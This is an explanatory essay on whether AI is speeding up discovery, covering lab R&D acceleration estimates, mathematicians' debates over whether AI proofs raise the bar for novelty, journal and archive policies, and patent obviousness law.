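Difficulty fits the evidence best, provided that it includes how hard a result is to verify and how thoroughly the field has already been searched, as well as how hard the problem is for the model. A program can confirm a vulnerability by running the attack, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid. A Stockfish change worth 1 Elo point raises the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, but luck alone moves the score over 20,000 games by 0.2 percentage points or more, so it takes far more games to confirm that the change helped. Volunteers have also spent over a decade finding the easy gains in Stockfish, whereas old software and neglected conjectures had never been searched so thoroughly.

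A good verifier is not enough to raise the rate of discovery. MIPLIB is a public library of planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A computer can check exactly, and with little computation, whether a proposed solution is valid and better than the previous one, yet METR found no rise in the rate of improvements. Specialised software was searching for solutions to these problems long before LLMs arrived, so an LLM has less to add than it has where people did the searching.

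In Epoch AI's October test, two models fell far short of a human training method. This supports the same conclusion for AI research, because neither secrecy nor a lack of money could have hidden a success in the test.

### Progress that the labs keep to themselves

Secrecy can't explain Stockfish or the matrix exponent, because few companies would gain by hiding progress on either. It is a serious explanation for training methods, which are worth a lot to the companies that find them. Anthropic also restricts what its public models will do to help develop frontier LLMs, so outsiders competing on nanoGPT may have weaker tools than the company's own staff.

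The best outside assessment of this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing its researchers and reading internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

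Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its rivals. That is good evidence that the labs hold valuable findings that the August series could not include, but not that they are making them at a rising rate. Also, a capability index measures models rather than discoveries, and it rises when a company buys more computing power.

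The amount of code, like the number of papers, is a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved. Then, in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this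 he meant AI systems that help to design, train and debug their successors.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If AI does 30% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the project still takes 73% of the time it used to. One person might call that 1.37-fold speed-up major, and another might be unable to distinguish it from the effect of a bigger budget. Incentives also differ between the two settings. A safety report is reassuring if AI research has not accelerated, while an executive benefits from telling investors and recruits that it has.

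Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster launch schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A company can release four versions of one generation in five weeks without doing four times as much research, and Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that the process runs without people. The October report is better evidence on the rate of discovery because it was designed to measure the whole process, but it predates three of the four models.

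## Have AI discoveries raised the bar for novelty?

If correct results become easy to produce, people may expect more of each one. The claim that AI has raised the bar for novelty can mean that journals demand more of a paper, that researchers stop counting a result as new if a model can produce it on request, or that patent law treats more inventions as obvious. Mathematicians have said a lot in support of the claim about researchers, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

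### Results that a model can produce on request

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Tim Gowers (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 he gave the model, which anyone could pay to use, some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. One concerned the number of different sums produced by adding every pair in a set of k whole numbers, including each number with itself. For example, {0, 1, 2} has five different sums and {0, 1, 3} has six, and these are the only possible counts for three numbers. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to produce every possible count for a set of size k, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. In 17 minutes the model showed that numbers up to a fixed multiple of k² are enough. For k = 20, this replaces a limit of about a million with a fixed multiple of 400. The model did this by replacing one ingredient of Nathanson's construction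 with a well-known, more efficient one.

Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, already had a construction, but its numbers grew exponentially with k because it used sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before. The model instead chose numbers with almost no coincidences among their sums, and added a fixed multiple of each. This kept about half of the useful relations, and the numbers grew only as a power of k. Rajagopal worked out that the power is at most 10h³. For sums of three numbers this is 270, while the lowest conceivable power is 3. Still, he called the idea original and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The model took just under two hours, including the write-up.

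Gowers judged the result to be a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics. He concluded that "the bar has just been raised", because supervisors used to give beginners gentle open problems, but now those problems also have to be too hard for an LLM. Students can use LLMs too, so he thinks their task is to prove something with a model that the model cannot prove alone. He doesn't know how far his conclusion applies outside combinatorics, since researchers in some fields start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads.

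Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Alon is one person, but his change in what he works on is better evidence than a prediction. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and does mathematics in his spare time, says that LLMs are clearly better at it than he is, but he carries on because he enjoys it and can turn their proofs into simpler and more general ones. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer, many of whom were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work.

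People have dropped a standard before once machines could meet it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that people treated chess as a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters, and then largely abandoned that measure. Unlike chess games, theorems can be useful to other people, whoever proved them. A machine's proof mainly takes away the theorem's value as evidence about a person who proves it.

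David Bessis makes a similar argument in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes theorems as the currency of his old profession. Solving a famous conjecture used to be reliable evidence that somebody had invented a new concept, so mathematicians gave out jobs and prizes for theorems even though much of the value lay in the concepts. Bessis is best known for proving a conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks the definitions that made the proof possible were his better work. An AI system can prove a theorem without inventing a concept, so a new theorem is no longer reliable evidence of a new concept.

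Bessis also thinks that AI can take away the reward for useful work. Volunteers had spent years on a readable Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems, which won her a Fields Medal. The company Math, Inc. built on their work and then announced its own version, which was 200,000 lines long and had no structure that others could easily reuse. The volunteers could still finish theirs, but they could no longer be first. Bessis then imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect that exact scenario. The actual proof came in November and had 17 million lines.

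His argument is an opinion about incentives, and not all the AI proofs fit it. Within weeks of the unit distance proof, Thomas Bloom and three others used related techniques on the sum-product conjecture, and Rajagopal found a real idea in the model's work on his problem. A machine's theorem can still come with a new idea, but readers can no longer assume that it does.

### What young mathematicians expect

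The best numbers come from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey published on 29 October 2026 by three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff. The respondents were 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that only 9% said it had risen. About 76% expected it to become harder to get a permanent post, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Almost all responded before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October.

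The researchers warn that the sample may not be representative because people chose whether to take part. If mathematicians whose prospects had worsened were twice as likely to answer as the rest, 70% in the sample would correspond to about 54% of the whole group, still a majority.

But the survey measured career expectations, which can fall because there are fewer jobs or the work has become less enjoyable, even if journals accept the same work as before. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports a finding more relevant to novelty, that some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work for fear that colleagues would use a model to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the respondent's group was still working on, and then presented an AI-generated proof. Open problems used to be fairly safe to discuss,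 because a rival needed months to solve them. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

A direct measurement would compare how referees judged papers of similar difficulty from before and after 2026. Neither the survey nor any of the mathematicians above makes this comparison.

### Could a public model have found it?

Gowers's remark suggests a simple test of novelty. Under this test, a result does not count as new if the best publicly available model can find it when given only the question that somebody could have asked before the result was known.

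This test's main attraction is that it is easy to carry out, but its result depends on when it is run. In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, public models solved only three of the ten lemmas, while Google's and OpenAI's own systems may have solved eight between them. By August, Claude Fable, a public model, could solve five of OpenAI's ten announced problems within a day. A thesis problem that public models can't solve when a student starts may be within their reach by the time the student finishes, and a result that counts as new by this test may already be easy for a company's private model. Using the model that was available when the paper was submitted would be fairer to the student, but it would not account for private models.

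It is also hard to define the bare question. For the Jacobian conjecture, somebody could ask whether it is true, or for a counterexample in three dimensions with a certain symmetry. The second question contains most of the discovery. Even a small change of wording can matter, as Kevin Barreto and Liam Price found when they hid from GPT-5.2 that a problem was unsolved. Once a result is online, later models may have trained on it, so repeating the test fairly requires an older model.

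The test is also harder to pass in fields where results are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain proof in one attempt. If Lean checks each attempt, 300 attempts will yield the proof 95% of the time. If the model has the same 1% chance of proposing the right cause of a disease, 300 attempts will very probably include that cause, but nobody can tell which proposal is right without experiments. The proof would therefore fail the test and the cause of the disease would pass, although the model was equally likely to think of both.

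Finally, the test measures how hard a result is to find, not whether it was worth finding. The provable statements that Barkeshli and colleagues describe include endless facts about long, patternless logical formulas. No model would find proofs of these facts, and nobody wants them. By contrast, a chatbot that knew what doctors in Vienna knew in the 1840s would have suggested in seconds that they wash their hands, but showing that handwashing worked still saved lives.

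So the test is useful only for deciding whether a problem is suitable for a student this year. As a definition of novelty, it would reward researchers for obscurity and for choosing fields where nobody can check the answers.

### What journals and archives require

Journals' rules on AI, where one might expect a higher bar for novelty to appear, mostly concern authorship and honesty. Since January 2023, *Nature* and its sister journals have refused to accept an LLM as an author and have asked researchers to describe how they used one. arXiv adopted a similar policy that year, under which a program cannot be an author and the people who sign a paper are responsible for everything in it, however they produced it. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of LLMs in papers for its 2026 meeting. None of these rules makes acceptance depend on whether a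 model could have found the result.

Two cases come closer to a change in the standard, in opposite directions. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because LLMs had made them easy to write. This raised the bar for those papers, but they mostly don't claim new results. In the same month Agents4Science, an experimental conference organised from Stanford, accepted only papers whose main author was an AI.

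Mathematicians have mostly asked companies to meet the existing standard. More than 3,000 people have signed the June 2026 *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They object to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper that others can evaluate, and want results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. The European Mathematical Society already tells mathematicians, in its code of practice, not to announce a theorem unless they can supply full details promptly.

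Gowers did not sign the declaration, although he agrees with most of it. He does not admire the current journal system and says he would be glad if a flood of AI papers made it unsustainable. He thinks the model's result on Nathanson's problem would definitely have been publishable if a person had found it, but he sees no point in sending it to a journal, since anyone can read it online and nobody needs the credit. He suggests a separate archive for machine results, which would accept a result only if a mathematician vouched for it or, better, a proof assistant had checked it. The archive might also require each result to answer a question from a human-written paper.

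This is the clearest case of a changed standard, because the same theorem would be published if a student proved it but archived if a model did. The outcome depends on who needs the credit rather than on the mathematics. To apply such a rule, an editor would have to know how the author found the proof, and an author who wants a job has a reason not to disclose this.

Meanwhile, the growing number of papers may be lowering standards in practice. The number of new combinatorics papers on arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, without a matching increase in competent referees. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI has done all the proving, checking and writing. He said that nobody has read these papers and that he expects nobody will.

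Referees could never check every line of a long paper. Klowden and Tao say experienced mathematicians rely on the "smell" of an argument, such as whether it has a clear strategy and where the difficult step comes. This worked because people who lacked good intuition usually wrote proofs that looked wrong. LLMs write proofs that look right even when they contain elementary mistakes, so smell is now a much weaker guide. Even if referees stay as good as they were, a journal that accepts 5% of poor papers will publish about 25 more of them for every 500 extra poor papers it receives.

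A journal could require a Lean proof with every paper. Gowers recently formalised a complicated paper with Aristotle without knowing any Lean, so this is less demanding than it was. The requirement would raise the bar for correctness but not for novelty or interest, because Lean's kernel also accepts rediscoveries and pointless theorems.

### If understanding becomes the standard

Some mathematicians think novelty was never the main point. After the first round of First Proof, Daniel Litt wrote an essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, in which he imagines that superintelligent machines have built a library of every possible proof. A mathematician who walked in could never write a new one, but Litt thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would start reading at once. "The job now is to try to understand things," he told Howlett, so in his view the library would not change the job.

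The library in the title comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Kirwin Hampshire, another mathematician, draws the opposite conclusion from it. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Hampshire asks why anyone should make an author keep writing when every masterpiece already exists and a librarian finishes each story as soon as the author begins it. He regards creating new mathematics as close to a religious experience, which reading can't replace. Litt has since become gloomier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that his talk "The End of Mathematics" described a worst case where AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to keep human experts. He considers this unlikely but urges mathematicians to act.

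The thought experiment mostly shows what each person already values. It also ignores the practical difficulty that almost all the proofs in a library of every proof would be ones nobody wants to read. The librarians would need a way to pick out the good ones, and doing that would become the scarce skill.

Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University develops Litt's point more systematically in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the residue of mathematical work. Its product is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild for themselves. On this view, AI has made the residue easy to produce and so exposed a mistake that universities and funders were already making when they paid for what they could count. He would ask of any announced result whether the complete argument is public, who chose the problem and when, who checked it independently,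 and whether there is a named person whom others can question. OpenAI's ten August results fail the last test because their write-ups are unsigned.

Collas supports his case with an example from before AI. In the 1970s William Thurston, later a Fields Medal winner, proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the subject. People left the field, although Thurston later wrote that there was plenty left to discover. This is one man's recollection, but it matches what Alon and the survey's respondents describe now.

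A standard based on understanding would reward explanation. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers imagines that one person gets an LLM to solve an important problem at the first attempt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. He thinks the explainer should get most of the credit. He also raises the worry that a later model might explain better than any person, and write each reader a textbook suited to their tastes. Michael Rubinstein already had help from three AI systems when he wrote his guide to the Riemann proof. Collas accepts that machines may one day choose good definitions as well, but replies that someone would still have to recognise a good choice.

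Judging mathematicians on understanding would set a different bar from novelty, since a clear explanation of an old theorem is not a discovery. It is not clearly a higher bar, and it would be harder to apply. Collas himself says that nobody can count understanding, so committees would have to rely on judgement, whereas theorems gave them something fairly objective. Bessis defends the old system for this reason, saying it kept mathematics unusually free of favouritism. How hiring committees will respond is still guesswork.

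### When is an invention obvious?

Patent law has written tests for novelty and obviousness. A US patent applicant must show that the invention is new and that, when they applied, it would not have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows all the relevant publications but has only ordinary ability. Under a 1966 Supreme Court decision, *Graham v. John Deere*, an examiner works out what earlier publications disclosed, how the invention differs from them and how skilled an ordinary worker was. The examiner can also consider whether others had tried and failed. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Court added that the imaginary worker has ordinary creativity, and that trying each of a small number of predictable options may be obvious. Mathematical formulas can't be patented, so the theorems of 2026 couldn't have been, but drugs, materials and enzymes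 can be.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that the imaginary worker should have the same tools as real ones. Examiners should assume that this worker uses AI once researchers routinely do, and should ask what would be obvious to a machine once machines routinely do the inventing. As machines improve, fewer inventions would qualify for patents, until hardly any did. Abbott suggested that examiners could look at whether standard machines can easily reproduce the invention, which is a legal version of the public-model test. He also led the campaign to have an AI system called DABUS recognised as an inventor, a claim that a US appeals court rejected in 2022.

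The law already deals with one fault of that test by fixing the date at which an invention must be non-obvious, but the others remain. For example, an examiner who runs a current model on a two-year-old application may be using a model that was trained on the published application.

A better prior could raise this bar without any change in the law. Suppose a chemist could test any of 10,000 compounds against a disease, and one of them works. Nobody had a reason to pick that one, so it was not obvious. Now suppose a model available to everyone cuts the list to 20, and the compound is on it. Testing 20 compounds is routine, but if only one works, a chemist could not have predicted success with any of them, and US courts generally require a reasonable expectation of success to find an invention obvious. If ten of the 20 worked, the case for calling the compound obvious would be much stronger.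 Between 22% and 35% of the protein binders that Claude designed stuck to their targets, which is between the 5% and 50% success rates in these two cases.

In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how AI should affect these judgements. Its questions included whether the ordinary worker should now be assumed to have AI tools, and whether machine-generated text should count as an earlier publication even if no person has read it. If such text counts, a company could publish machine-generated descriptions of millions of compounds and stop anyone from patenting them.

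Comments closed in July 2024, and by the end of 2025 the office had issued no new guidance on the ordinary worker's tools. It did address inventorship in November 2025, when it withdrew its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, so the inventor is still the person who conceived the invention. In October 2025 it began a trial in which software searches for earlier publications before the examiner starts and sends the applicant the closest matches. Better searches could well lead to more rejections, but only by applying the existing standard more thoroughly.

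Abbott's argument is therefore a proposal about what the law should do, and examiners are not yet following it. A falling share of successful applications in the fields that adopted AI earliest would be evidence that the bar was rising in practice, although a rush of poor applications would have the same effect. There is also a case against letting the bar rise as far as Abbott foresees. A drug patent rewards a company for years of trials as well as for the idea. If nearly every compound counted as obvious, companies could still come up with new drugs quickly, but they would have much less reason to test whether those drugs work.
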